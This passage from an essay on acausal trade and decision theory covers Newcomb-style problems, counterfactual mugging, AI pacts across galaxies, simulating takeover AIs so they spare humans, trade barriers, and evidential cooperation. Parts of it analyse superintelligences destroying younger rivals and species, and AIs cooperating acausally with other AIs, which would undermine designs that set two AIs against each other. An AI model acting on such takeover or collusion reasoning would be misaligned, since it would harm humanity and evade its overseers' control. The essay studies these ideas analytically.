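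The argument also covers less accurate predictors. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (CDT is causal decision theory), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time. She could achieve this by simulating you half the time and otherwise deciding at random whether to fill the box. Your chance of being the simulation is then a quarter or a third, depending on which anthropic rule you use. Both are well above the roughly 0.1 per cent at which taking only one box becomes the better choice.

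Cooper and colleagues extend this to many other problems, but the approach can fail when a small change in the agent's policy causes a sudden jump in how others behave. It is also hard to apply when the predictor doesn't run a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything certain to act as it does, including a mere prediction. This is a bigger assumption than supposing you might be a detailed simulation with thoughts like yours, because if the distant AI only proves a theorem about the Earth AI's code, the proof doesn't contain a mind that could wonder whether it is real.

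A causal agent would also bind itself to take one box if it could do so before the predictor examined it, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box. But the Earth AI can't use this method with an AI in an unreachable galaxy, because nothing it does to its own code can affect the other AI's prediction.

### Two stars a thousand light years apart

Suppose that in Older Brother's two-star example, each AI has a 50 per cent chance of being the stronger. Without the pact, the stronger AI takes resources worth 100 and the weaker gets nothing. Under the pact, the stronger shares them.

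| How an AI values resources | No pact | Equal split | A mixed use that gives each 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Square-root utility | 5 | 7.07 | 8.94 |

With square-root utility, winning everything is worth the square root of 100, or 10, so an even chance of it is worth 5. A guaranteed half is worth the square root of 50, or about 7.07, so the pact is better. With linear utility, the pact and the gamble are both worth 50. But if one AI wants metal for sculptures and the other wants starlight for computing, both might get 80 from the same star systems. The pact would then be better than the gamble with either kind of utility.

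The odds are even only if the two AIs are certain to wake at nearly the same time. An AI that wakes and sees nothing unusual in the sky knows that the other hadn't started expanding by a thousand years ago. Suppose each civilisation was equally likely to build its AI at any time in a 10,000-year period, and this AI wakes halfway through. The other AI either woke in the last 1,000 years or will wake in the next 5,000, so the chance that it is ahead is one in six. Refusing the pact is then worth 83 with linear utility, more than the 80 from mixed use. With square-root utility it is worth 8.3, more than an equal split but less than mixed use.

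Naclador, a reader of Slate Star Codex, argued similarly that a superintelligence arising very early in the universe's history can be fairly sure that no other is ahead of it, so it has little reason to promise anything.

Much of the two-star pact doesn't need acausal reasoning, because the two AIs will eventually meet. Suppose each can bind itself on waking, and each can read the other's code when they meet. An AI could adopt the rule "if I am stronger, I share with anyone who would have shared with me". If it turns out to be weaker, its rule will cause a stronger AI with the same rule to share, so even a causal agent has a reason to adopt the rule. The acausal part is that the two AIs have to arrive at matching rules without discussing them.

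### Why should the winner pay?

Suppose the AIs did not bind themselves to the pact. They meet, and one finds that it is much stronger. Keeping the pact would leave it only 50, but it can take 100, and the weaker AI can't stop it.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) poses the same question with money. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid it $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Now you know that paying will only lose you $100.

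Finding that you are the stronger AI is like seeing the coin land tails. With square-root utility, an equal split lowers the stronger AI's utility from 10 to 7.07 and raises the weaker one's from 0 to 7.07. If an AI is equally likely to be either, a policy of sharing gives it about 2.07 more utility on average than not sharing, but the stronger AI already knows that sharing would leave it worse off.

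According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay Omega. An evidential agent refuses because, once it has seen the coin, learning that it had paid would only be bad news. An updateless agent pays because paying is part of the best policy for someone who doesn't yet know how the coin will land. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory should lead to the same answer, since a functional agent also considers cases other than the one it observes.

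| Decision theory | Newcomb's problem | Exchange with a near-copy | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both boxes | Keep | Refuse |
| Evidential | One box | Give | Refuse |
| Functional | One box | Give | Pay |
| Updateless | One box | Give | Pay |

(The causal answers assume that the agent is sure it isn't a simulation.)

So an evidential agent might trade with a near-copy in an unreachable galaxy and still refuse to share with a neighbour it has beaten. For the pact in Alexander's story to work, the stronger AI must believe that similar agents choose alike and also keep acting on an uncertainty it no longer has.

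### For and against paying

One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* defended paying by imagining that Omega tells you that you would have received $10,000 if you had been the kind of person who pays. You would wish you were that kind of person, but you can be only if you pay when the coin lands tails.

Paying looks even better in a symmetrical version, where Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands and gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 every time, and one that never pays gets nothing. This is a good reason not to dismiss policies of paying as foolish. But the payer here is always rewarded in the world it actually lives in, while the winner of the two-star contest gets nothing back.

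Schwarz's main criticism concerns a similar case. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1. A functional agent refuses to pay, because a blackmailer who expected a refusal would probably have left it alone. Schwarz replies, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He also questions the claim that functional agents do better. They may face blackmail less often but do worse once they face it, so which agents do better depends on whether you compare whole lives or single decisions. He accepts that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

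Designers who want an AI to share could avoid the dispute by making it care about others. Schwarz points out that an agent that cares about its twin will cooperate with it under causal decision theory. Likewise, a friendly AI that cared about aliens would spare them even if no pact required it. This doesn't help a newcomer that has to rely on the elder's values, though.

Another objection involves a second predictor, No-mega, who gives you $10,000 only if you would have refused to pay Omega. If p is your chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only when p is below about 33 per cent. An updateless agent can handle this, but its answer depends on how likely it considered each predictor before meeting one. A new superintelligence would have to estimate how many older ones reward mercy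 and how many reward ruthlessness, without having met any.

An AI must also decide how much of what it knows to ignore. In the two-star model, an AI that ignores everything about its own position gives itself even odds of being the stronger, and accepts an equal split if it has square-root utility. An AI that ignores only the result of the contest, but remembers when it woke and what the sky looked like, may give itself five chances in six and refuse the equal split. Both follow an updateless policy, but from different starting points. Somebody has to choose the starting point, and an AI that already knows it is winning has an obvious reason to choose one that favours it.

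The stakes can be much higher than $100. Another reader imagined Omega saying that it would have turned ten regions the size of the observable universe into a paradise if the coin had landed the other way, and that it now wants you to destroy ours. An updateless agent agrees if it gave the coin even odds and simply adds up the value of each region. A friendly AI's makers might reasonably object to dying for a bargain meant to benefit people who never existed.

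### What the winner still doesn't know

Even a causal agent that sees itself win may have a reason to share, because it might be in a simulation that a stronger AI is running to find out how it would have behaved if it had won.

Suppose mixed use gives each side 80. A winner that shares gets 80 instead of 100 if its victory is real. If the victory is simulated, sharing leads the stronger AI outside to give the real loser 80 instead of nothing. Let q be the chance that the victory is simulated. Sharing gains 80q and loses 20(1 − q), so it is worthwhile when q is above 20 per cent. If every elder ran exactly one such simulation before dealing with a weaker AI, and an AI were equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker side, about half of the victories an AI might experience would be simulated. But an elder that could tell from the newcomer's code whether it would share would not need to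 run any simulations.

The winner might also meet somebody stronger later. If a later elder would leave 80 to an AI that had shared and nothing to one that hadn't, sharing is worth 80 whether or not the elder comes. Keeping everything is worth 100 × (1 − e), where e is the chance that such an elder comes, so sharing is again better when e is above 20 per cent. This reasoning is entirely causal, like behaving well because somebody may check. It becomes weaker as the AI explores and finds nobody, while an updateless agent's reason to share doesn't.

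### Can an AI that doesn't exist make demands?

Older Brother appeals to Parfit's hitchhiker to defend its demand that 9-tsiak spare the species that would build it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of that problem, the ride out of the desert costs $1,000, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies 99 per cent of the time. On average, someone who would pay loses $10,990, mostly because the driver occasionally misjudges them, while someone who wouldn't pay loses $990,000. Causal and evidential agents who can't bind themselves see no point in paying once they are in town, so the driver usually detects that they won't pay and leaves them to die.

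The comparison with Older Brother fails in several ways. The traveller exists when the driver makes her choice, she can study his face, and he can give her money. An elder deciding whether to leave a species alone has to guess what AI the species will build. That AI could repay the elder, but usually only with resources the elder could have taken for itself. A sensible elder might still spare a species because it valued something it couldn't make itself, such as an unfamiliar culture, rather than because it expected repayment.

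That leaves Older Brother's threat to destroy any AI that would not have spared Older Brother's makers. Loquat, a Slate Star Codex reader, correctly objected that if another AI had consumed those makers, Older Brother would never have existed and could not punish anybody.

But 9-tsiak doesn't know which world it is in. An elder that does exist might inspect its policy and punish it for what it would have done elsewhere. Suppose that 9-tsiak has to give up 1 of its 100 units to spare young species, and that a punishing elder would take all 100. Sparing them is then worth 99, and consuming them is worth 100 × (1 − e), where e is now the chance that such an elder exists and finds out. Sparing is better when e is above 1 per cent. The threat works only because somebody strong might exist, so it is misleading to describe this ordinary fear of punishment as a nonexistent AI having power over 9-tsiak.

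As 9-tsiak objected, an elder has nothing to gain by carrying out this threat, and Loquat noted that an AI that has been consuming young civilisations may be large enough to win the war. An elder could have an updateless reason to punish, but only if it ignored its own existence. That is stranger than ignoring the result of a coin toss, because an agent can remember not knowing how a coin would land but has never been unsure whether it would exist.

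Schwarz gives an example of where such reasoning can lead. Someone knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born. He values existing, even miserably, so the theory recommends that he have children. Someone in his position who followed causal decision theory would remain childless and have a much better life. A defender could reply that the example is unrealistic, because few fathers and sons face the same choice in the same way. But that objection makes Older Brother's demand equally doubtful, because an alien elder and an AI that humans might build have even less in common.

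Different possible AIs would also make conflicting demands, so an elder can't satisfy them all. Seth, another Slate Star Codex reader, observed that a species whose religion changed after it saw stars disappear would build an AI with the changed values, and that this AI would exist only because of the interference. Other possible AIs could exist only if an elder left their makers alone. Seth concluded that there was no point in worrying about the AIs an elder didn't satisfy, since they will never exist.

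### Destroying the younger rivals

A reader called suntzuanime proposed the opposite policy, which is to destroy every younger AI and every species that might build one, and joked that an AI that has not been destroyed must be the oldest. Chevron replied that an older AI might not have arrived yet.

If everybody followed this policy in the two-star model, each AI would have a 50% chance of getting 100, the same as with no pact. An AI that shared unconditionally would do worse, because it would give up half when it won and still get nothing when it lost. So reasonable superintelligences may not all choose the pact, although 9-tsiak assumes they will.

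An AI that shares only with those who would have shared with it does exactly as well against a destroyer as another destroyer would, and gains whatever the pact is worth when it meets an AI like itself. If checking the other side's policy takes few resources, this rule is at least as good as destroying everyone, and sometimes better.

That argument doesn't protect a species that hasn't yet built an AI, because there is no policy to check. Loquat suggested making peace with existing AIs but conquering anyone who might build a new one. This would have been fatal to us, but it is probably the best policy readers proposed for a selfish causal agent that doesn't expect punishment.

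### Where this leaves the idea

Acausal trade between near-copies is coherent if you accept evidential or functional decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory can also take part when it might be a simulation. The trade does not require anyone to change the past. It is incoherent to claim that an AI can exert power in a world where it never exists, or that its choices could bring about its own creation after the fact.

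The most important dispute is whether a stronger AI that knows it has won would still share with a weaker one. It will if it bound itself to share beforehand, or if it is updateless and started from enough ignorance. Otherwise, it has a reason to share only if it thinks it might be in a simulation or face a stronger rival. Nobody has an argument that would compel a victorious agent to be generous if it considers only what its actions cause. A newcomer that relies on acausal trade is therefore betting that the elder or its makers settled on a decision theory that favors sharing, though human philosophers still disagree about which decision theory is right.

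## Could acausal trade work between real superintelligences?

In the exchange of stars between the Earth AI and a distant AI, each already knew that the other existed, what it wanted and how it reasoned. A real superintelligence would have to work these things out from inside its own part of the universe. To trade with an agent it could never contact, it would have to:

1. infer that possible partners exist;
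2. estimate what they want;
3. predict whether they would give anything in return;
4. choose how much to give, and to whom;
5. pay, by using some of its own resources for other agents' goals.

If the universe is infinite, trading partners almost certainly exist, because nearly every kind of possible agent exists somewhere. But some of them want crystals and others want crystals destroyed, so the Earth AI still needs to know how common each kind is. If the universe is finite and Earth's civilisation is alone in it, the AI wastes any resources it uses for acausal trade.

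The AI could estimate what others want by simulating how other species and their AIs develop. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* argues that any simulation of Earth would help traders, whatever its purpose, because it would show who holds power after people build advanced AI, what they value and whether they want to trade. Someone who ran the simulation for entertainment could sell the results. But each simulation shows only how one possible world would develop, and the trader must still guess how many real worlds resemble it.

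A distant partner cannot help with some goals. In his 2017 series of posts *Acausal trade*, Stuart Armstrong gives the example of an agent that wants a network whose members all know one another's names. A distant AI could build a second network, but its members would not know the names of anyone in the first.

Choosing terms is hard because the two sides can't negotiate. If they have different ideas of fairness, each may predict that the other would reject its terms, and then neither does what the other wants. Armstrong expects the agents that accept the widest range of deals as fair to have the most partners, though they would gain less from each. An AI that makes crystals for its partner never finds out whether they were the right kind, so it can't correct a mistake.

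Most of these problems would disappear if all the agents already followed one shared policy, since each could carry out its own part. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* points out that assuming a shared policy doesn't explain how agents that had never thought about each other would come to have one.

### The cost of not knowing your partner

Suppose the Earth AI sets aside a galaxy of 100 billion stars for an unknown trading partner, which is equally likely to have any of about a million (2^20) value systems. If the AI divides the galaxy equally among them, each gets about 95,000 stars. Each additional yes-or-no question about the partner's values that the AI can't answer halves that share. With 80 unanswered questions instead of 20, even all the resources within reach, which Soares puts at about 10^24 star systems, would provide only about one star system for each value system.

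This ruins a contribution meant for one recipient, but a large network can cope with it. If a million AIs with different value systems all give in this way, each receives a millionth of a contribution from every other AI, or about one full contribution in total. The waste comes from giving to value systems that nobody has. If the same million AIs can't tell which value systems are real and spread their contributions over 2^30 of them, each AI receives only about a thousandth of a contribution. They gain from trade only if a star is worth more than a thousand times as much to its recipient as to the AI that gives it up.

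Agents gain more from trade when one product serves several goals. Armstrong suggests that if one agent likes staples and another likes green things, both can make green staples with almost no loss to either.

### Paying an AI to spare its makers

David Matolcsi and Nate Soares have disagreed about how much this uncertainty matters. Matolcsi proposed that people should plan to use a friendly AI, if they build one, to simulate unfriendly AIs that have just taken over a planet. Any simulated AI that spared the planet's people would get a reward in the real universe. An unfriendly AI that had really taken over couldn't tell that it wasn't simulated, so it might spare its makers too. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, the people giving the reward would live in other branches of history, where humans had succeeded in building a friendly AI.

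Matolcsi illustrated this with two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. One of them is in a simulation, and neither knows which. The simulated AI gets ten real planets if it gives up a simulated one, while the real AI gets nothing for giving up a planet. Each AI expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 planets by giving one up, so both should do it, even though they are quite unlike each other.

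Soares replied that the example is unrealistic because it has only two AIs. The number of different AIs that might take over somewhere is astronomically large, and simulators could run only a tiny fraction of them. The people who would know exactly which AI to simulate are mostly the ones who built it and were killed by it.

Matolcsi answered that the unfriendly AI is just as ignorant as the simulators. Suppose half of all civilisations build friendly AIs, and each friendly AI simulates two takeovers. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that has just taken over should assign a probability of two thirds to being in a simulation. Details such as its planet's gravity or its programmer's name are equally surprising in either case, so they shouldn't change its estimate.

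A small example shows where the two differ. Suppose 1,000 histories look plausible but only 10 of them really happen, each ending in a takeover, and simulators run 20 histories picked at random from the 1,000. If an AI could tell that its history was one of the real 10, it would know there was only about a 2 per cent chance that anybody had simulated that history. Otherwise, it would know only that 20 of the 30 takeovers were simulated.

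Soares thinks simulators would mostly produce histories that never happened. He compares this to guessing the positions of gas molecules that started in one corner of a chamber and have since spread through it. It is easy to invent a plausible arrangement, but almost none of the invented ones would lead back to the corner if you ran time backwards. He also thinks an AI would accept the simplest explanation of what it sees, which is that it is real. Matolcsi doubts that a young AI could recognise real histories better than a superintelligence with a galaxy's worth of computers. That seems right, but Soares's argument from simplicity doesn't require this ability. There is also no settled theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe should judge such explanations.

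The successful civilisations also need a reason to offer this deal. With a two-thirds chance of being simulated, an AI that values planets equally accepts any reward above half a planet. Each successful civilisation runs two simulations, so it gives up at least one planet in rewards for every planet it saves elsewhere. A civilisation that only wanted as many happy people as possible could do as well by settling its own planet instead. The deal makes sense for civilisations that care especially about people in danger, or that have so many planets that one more is worth little to them.

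### Where to start trading

One proposed remedy is for many civilisations to pool payments, as in an insurance scheme, by agreeing that the successful ones will pay to protect the unsuccessful. Soares objects that a pool still has to direct its payments to the right AIs. This objection is strong when the AI being paid gives nothing to the pool, because pooling the payments of a million members who don't know which AIs to pay helps only if the members are paying each other.

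Matolcsi suggests starting instead with a group that everyone would find obvious, an idea he credits largely to a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Such a group would be a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it, like the station clock where two friends might look for each other. Matolcsi's example is the winners of the AI race in every branch of history that has split off since the day ChatGPT came out. These winners, human or AI, would share a past and could guess each other's values fairly well. Once they had a deal, they could approach a wider group together, and then a still wider one.

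Matolcsi expects each expansion of the trading group to be harder than the last, because the partners' values become stranger and it is less clear which group is the obvious one to form. An older alien superintelligence would have no reason to treat an event on Earth as a starting point, so an Earth AI would start trading with it late in this process, if at all.

### Armstrong's double decrease

An AI gives less when its partner may not exist, and so does the partner. Armstrong calculated the effect for two agents that are mirror images of each other. Each agent finds it steadily harder to raise the other's utility. After it has given x units, giving a small additional amount reduces its own utility by x times that amount. Giving x units in total therefore reduces its own utility by x²/2.

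If each agent is certain that the other exists, each gives 1 unit, loses 0.5 by giving it, and receives 1. If each thinks the other exists with probability q, each stops giving when the loss per additional unit would exceed q, so it gives q units and loses q²/2. It receives q units with probability q, so its expected gain is q² − q²/2 = q²/2.

| Chance that the partner exists | Each gives | Each pays | Each expects to receive | Expected gain |
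|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50 per cent | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 10 per cent | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

A partner that is ten times less likely to exist is worth a hundred times less, which Armstrong calls the double decrease. Having many possible partners can make up for this, because the gains from separate partners add together. But for the same expected number of partners, certainty is still better. A hundred partners that certainly exist are worth 50, while a thousand that each have a 10 per cent chance of existing are worth only 5.

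The double decrease disappears if the agents settle their terms as though none of them knew which of them would exist. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong describes them as souls waiting to be born. In the mirror-image case, each agent would agree to give a full unit if it came to exist. But an agent that knows it exists expects to receive q, the probability that its partner exists, and give up 0.5. If q is 10 per cent, it expects a net loss of 0.4. Only an updateless agent that ignored even the knowledge that it exists would keep such a deal. If agents join only when they expect to gain, the network shrinks further.

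An unusual AI has less to gain from acausal trade. Distant agents have only a statistical picture of which other agents exist, so they can't learn that a particular exception exists. *Acausal trade* describes a person who gains control of humanity's resources and whose decision theory happens to be unrelated to everyone else's. Distant agents would treat humanity the same way regardless, so this person could keep all the resources without losing anything. Humanity can't plan such an exception, because distant agents could predict it. Armstrong points out that if every agent were unusual enough, there might be no acausal trade at all.

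### Building an AI that won't trade

Some designers would want to prevent acausal trade, for example if they were relying on two AIs to work against each other. In *Acausal trade barriers* (2015), Armstrong imagined Clippy, which wants paperclips, and Stapley, which wants staples. They are identical apart from their goals and locations. Each can make either one of the item it wants or ten of the item the other wants. Since they reason identically, both cooperate by making the other's item, and each gets ten of the item it wants.

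Armstrong's barrier makes Clippy count the number of paperclips minus the number there would be if an unlikely accident had kept Clippy from being switched on. If both AIs cooperate, Stapley makes the ten paperclips. It can't see whether Clippy is on, so it would have made them anyway, and Clippy counts 10 − 10 = 0. If both keep to their own goals, Clippy counts 1 − 0 = 1. If Stapley is changed in the same way, both stop trading.

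*“Fully” acausal trade* (2019) explains that the barrier works against a partner in the next universe but not against one in the next room, because Clippy and that partner will interact after they have decided. It also fails when the partner is simulating Clippy, since a simulator can see whether Clippy is on. Armstrong suggested that the AI could give little weight to worlds that look simulated, though it would then behave badly if it really were in a simulation. A reader raised a different worry, that an AI which counts only what it adds might replace other producers with machines of its own.

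The makers of a friendly AI might accept these drawbacks if they feared the AI would do favours for aliens at their expense. They would also give up any favours the aliens might have done for them.

### Can a weaker mind predict a stronger one?

A newcomer may be unable to simulate an elder, but it doesn't need to know everything the elder will do. A beginner can predict that a chess grandmaster will win without being able to predict any of the moves. Similarly, a newcomer might work out that a certain kind of agent returns favours without knowing what that agent will build. People do something like this when they rely on a stranger's incentives, though they usually have experience of other strangers.

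Suppose that, in the exchange of stars, the newcomer gives when it predicts that the elder will give too. The elder should then give only if the newcomer's prediction is right more than two thirds of the time, which is the same threshold as for two near-copies.

An elder that understood the newcomer perfectly could still have no reason to give if the newcomer couldn't tell a generous elder from a selfish one. Abstract reasoning about policies is therefore enough only if it lets the newcomer tell them apart fairly reliably. With many partners, random mistakes about individual elders would average out, but a mistake about elders in general would affect the newcomer's judgment of all of them.

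### Evidential cooperation

Evidential cooperation means helping distant agents because your choice is evidence that similar agents make the same choice. It doesn't require anyone to simulate a particular partner. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduced it with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, who called this way of reasoning superrationality.

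An organiser writes to twenty people, asking each to choose whether to cooperate or defect without consulting the others. Cooperating gives every other player $2, and defecting gives the player $5. Each player therefore earns $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do. But each gets $38 if everybody cooperates and only $5 if everybody defects. The organiser also tells the players that they were chosen because they think alike about strange problems.

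On this view, you should cooperate if doing so raises your estimate of the others' chances of cooperating enough to outweigh the $5 you give up. Each of the 19 others gives you $2 by cooperating, so you expect a net gain if your estimate for each one rises by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

Oesterheld applies this to a large universe:

1. The universe probably contains many agents that think about such choices in much the way you do.
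2. Some of them have different goals, and some of those care about what happens where you live.
3. You can sometimes do a lot for their goals at little cost to your own, and they can sometimes do the same for you.
4. If you take such opportunities, that is evidence that they do too.
5. So you should expect to get more of what you want by helping.

Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and there is hardly any left near you. You could reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to you, or help build a society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who want them. Somewhere else, an agent that cares only about art may live in a world full of art, but also full of suffering that it could easily relieve. If you both reason the same way, you both do better by promoting what the other values.

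This differs from a trade because the agent you help doesn't have to be the one that helps you. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. No two of them can trade, but if all three reason alike and choose to help, all three benefit. Oesterheld concludes that you should help cooperative agents even when they can't help you, because your choice is evidence about whether agents you can't help will help you.

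An elder that accepted this argument might spare a much weaker newcomer, even though the newcomer could offer it nothing. Elsewhere, other AIs will be much stronger than agents that share the elder's goals, and the elder wants those AIs to show restraint. This reason applies only if the elder cares about places it will never see. The newcomer would also have to be a cooperator, since Oesterheld argues that helping non-cooperators brings no such benefit.

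### Treutlein's model

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) turns the argument into a formal bargaining problem. Each agent has a type, which includes its goals and circumstances, and it has beliefs about how common the other types are. Treutlein assumes that an agent's total utility is the sum of what every agent in the universe contributes to it. This assumption fits an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, but not one that wants the average paperclip to be as good as possible.

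When there are a great many agents, what an AI does with its own region hardly affects its total. What matters is how agents of each type behave in general. Cooperation benefits a type if

(share of other types) × (gain from each) > (share of its own type) × (loss from each).

Suppose there are only two goals, and each cooperating agent gives up 1 unit of its own to produce 3 units of the other. If a share s of all agents have your goal, your goal gains 3(1 − s) and loses s. Cooperation therefore benefits your goal only when s is below 75 per cent. Above that, too few agents have the other goal to make up for the loss.

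An AI's own existence is some evidence that AIs like it are common, so each type may think the other is rarer than it is. Treutlein finds that this sharply reduces the gains from trade in some cases. Suppose each AI can divide its resources between the two types' goals, and the share an AI gives to a goal produces value equal to the share's square root. The best symmetric deals are then as follows, with values averaged over all distant agents.

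| Belief that another agent has the other goal | Share of resources each gives | Value without cooperation | Value with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 25 per cent | 10 per cent | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 10 per cent | 1.2 per cent | 0.900 | 0.906 |

Halving the belief from 50 to 25 per cent cuts the gain to about a fifth, which is an example of Armstrong's double decrease. With logarithmic utility, which flattens out faster, Treutlein finds that the gains are larger and fall more slowly as the belief decreases.

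Ordinary game theory predicts no cooperation in this model, because each agent does best by ignoring the others. Treutlein instead uses the dependency equilibrium, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced in 2007. It is a set of shared beliefs about what everyone will do, in which each agent's choice looks best given what that choice would indicate about the others. Two AIs in the prisoner's dilemma could both believe that they will either both spare or both attack. Sparing then looks better, so both spare. But the theory assumes the link between the two choices, and it gives a real AI no way to work out how closely its choices match anybody else's.

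### Is the correlation strong enough?

Your choice may be very weak evidence of what aliens will choose. Hofstadter tried a similar game with twenty friends, and 14 defected, so even people who know each other and get the same letter don't all reason alike.

A huge number of partners can make up for a weak correlation when the players all have different goals, as in the donation game. With a million other players, cooperation pays if it makes each of them just 0.00025 percentage points more likely to cooperate. But in a large universe, many agents share your goal, and your choice is also evidence that they will give something up. If half of all agents share your goal, and each can give up 1 unit to provide 3 for the other goal, as before, then cooperation is worthwhile only if your choice raises the probability that agents with the other goal cooperate by at least a third as much as it does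 for agents with yours, however many agents there are.

Oesterheld also argues that an agent's choice is stronger evidence about what others will do when the agent knows less about them. Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely that 90 per cent or 10 per cent of agents like it cooperate. An AI that treats its own choice as typical should then expect 82 per cent of the others to cooperate if it cooperates, but only 18 per cent if it defects. If it already knew that the true figure was 90 per cent, its own choice would give it no further evidence. A superintelligence that studied aliens in detail could therefore weaken its own reason to cooperate with them, although it would be better able to make an ordinary acausal trade.

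This kind of influence has another limit, which Chi and Aldred (2024) discuss in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*. You can use it only by thinking about it and acting on your conclusion. If you would have been kind anyway, your kindness may be evidence that others are kind, but the theory did not lead you to offer more help. The relevant agents are those whose decisions also depend on this reasoning, and they may be a small fraction of all intelligent life.

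### Which values, and which compromise?

An AI can't help agents whose goals it doesn't know. Oesterheld thinks evolution gives at least weak evidence about those goals. Natural selection and competition between cultures probably favour some values on many planets, such as concern for offspring or for fair dealing within a group. He also suggests leaving most of the work to our descendants, who should be better at it, and focusing for now on making sure future AIs reason well about acausal cooperation.

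Even if the agents knew each other's goals, they would have to settle on the same compromise without talking. Treutlein shows that they miss possible gains unless they all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities. Suppose one AI could give up 1 forest to produce 2 crystals, and a distant one could give up 1 crystal to produce 2 forests. If both did so, there would be one more forest and one more crystal in total.

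Many sets of weights are possible, and Treutlein's equilibrium result doesn't determine which set to use, because any outcome that every agent prefers to no cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium. Oesterheld favoured weights that give all cooperators the same gains. A simple alternative is to rescale everyone's utilities to vary by the same amount and then maximise their sum, but Treutlein warns that this can leave some agents worse off than if they had never cooperated. For example, if every star produced slightly more utility on the forest lover's scale than on the crystal lover's, the sum would be highest with forests everywhere. Treutlein considers the Nash bargaining solution a plausible Schelling point, because it follows from a few reasonable conditions that aliens might also discover.

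The Nash solution needs a disagreement point, and agents that never negotiate have no obvious one. They could use what each would do if it ignored the others, or if it used threats to strengthen its bargaining position. Treutlein shows that the second option can leave an agent worse off than it would be without cooperation.

Smaller groups may also break away if, say, the AIs that want forests and the AIs that want crystals would do better by cooperating only with each other. Treutlein proves that there is always a compromise no group would want to leave, if utilities add up as he assumes and any group that leaves expects the worst the others might do in pursuing their own goals. If the others would instead go back to ignoring everyone, there may be no such compromise. Two groups that cooperate can also harm a third, for example by filling their regions with something it hates.

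### Infinitely many agents

If the universe is infinite, it may already contain infinitely many forests and deserts. Adding more forests then changes neither total, so an AI that compares totals has no reason to do anything, let alone cooperate. Armstrong and Treutlein avoid this problem by assuming a finite number of agents.

A common response is to compare averages instead of totals. If civilisations are spread evenly through space and all of them cooperate, the number of forests per galaxy rises inside any large enough sphere, wherever its centre is. An AI could prefer this even though the total number of forests is infinite whether or not they cooperate. The method works less well if civilisations are spread unevenly, because the average can then depend on the order in which you count the galaxies. But infinity is a problem for almost any AI that cares about the whole universe, whether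 or not it cooperates with anyone. An infinite universe also guarantees that close copies of the AI exist, so the case for evidential cooperation doesn't need that as a separate assumption.

### How much difference would it make?

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden tentatively estimates that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) with distant evolved aliens should make people today care 1.5 to 10 times as much about helping such civilisations as they otherwise would. The multiplier would make no difference to someone who didn't care about them at all. He treats misaligned AIs as a separate group of possible partners, and lists making them sympathetic to evidential cooperation as one possible measure.

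In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden thinks that the argument also applies to other humans, and that people who mainly want to create good futures should care more about the goals of people who mainly want to prevent terrible ones, and vice versa. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and its predecessor produced some of the early research on the subject, but CLR's *Overview* says that it isn't one of CLR's current priorities.

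### Would a benevolent AI gain more than a narrow one?

A narrow goal such as making paperclips is easy to serve from a distance because the instructions are short, every paperclip counts, and a paperclip maximiser values one in another galaxy as much as one nearby. But there are many possible narrow goals, and distant agents have little reason to guess that somebody wants paperclips rather than corkscrews. Human flourishing is much harder to describe. According to Armstrong, this makes it harder to trade for, and an AI that wanted only unique lives would also gain less as the universe filled up with near-duplicates.

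A benevolent AI doesn't need distant agents to understand humans, though. If it cares about any being that can suffer, distant agents can help it by treating the creatures in their own regions well. Many species that evolved in groups may want something similar, so a distant agent is much more likely to guess this goal than a particular narrow one. The goal may also take few resources to serve. A paperclip maximiser that needed to run simulations might give up very few paperclips to avoid simulating minds in pain, and a benevolent AI might value that enormously.

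Agents that are already kind would provide some of this help without any cooperation. Cooperation would add help from agents that wouldn't otherwise care. The benevolent AI would have to give them things they want, such as paperclips, and it couldn't bargain with kindness it would have shown anyway. It would also have to refuse some partners, such as an AI that wanted it to create suffering.

A benevolent AI probably has more to gain from acausal trade than one with narrow goals, as long as it cares about distant beings and other agents practise evidential cooperation at all. It also has more to lose from extortion, because the worst a distant AI can do to a paperclip maximiser is make no paperclips.

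## Should a new superintelligence follow norms it attributes to older ones?

An AI that can't identify particular trading partners could instead follow rules it expects most older superintelligences to accept. In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that such rules may exist and that humans have reason to build an AI that would follow them.

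### The cosmic host

Bostrom's cosmic host is whoever has the preferences and agreements that prevail at the largest scale of everything that exists. It could be one being or a great many. He thinks that there probably is a host, because there are several ways for one to exist:

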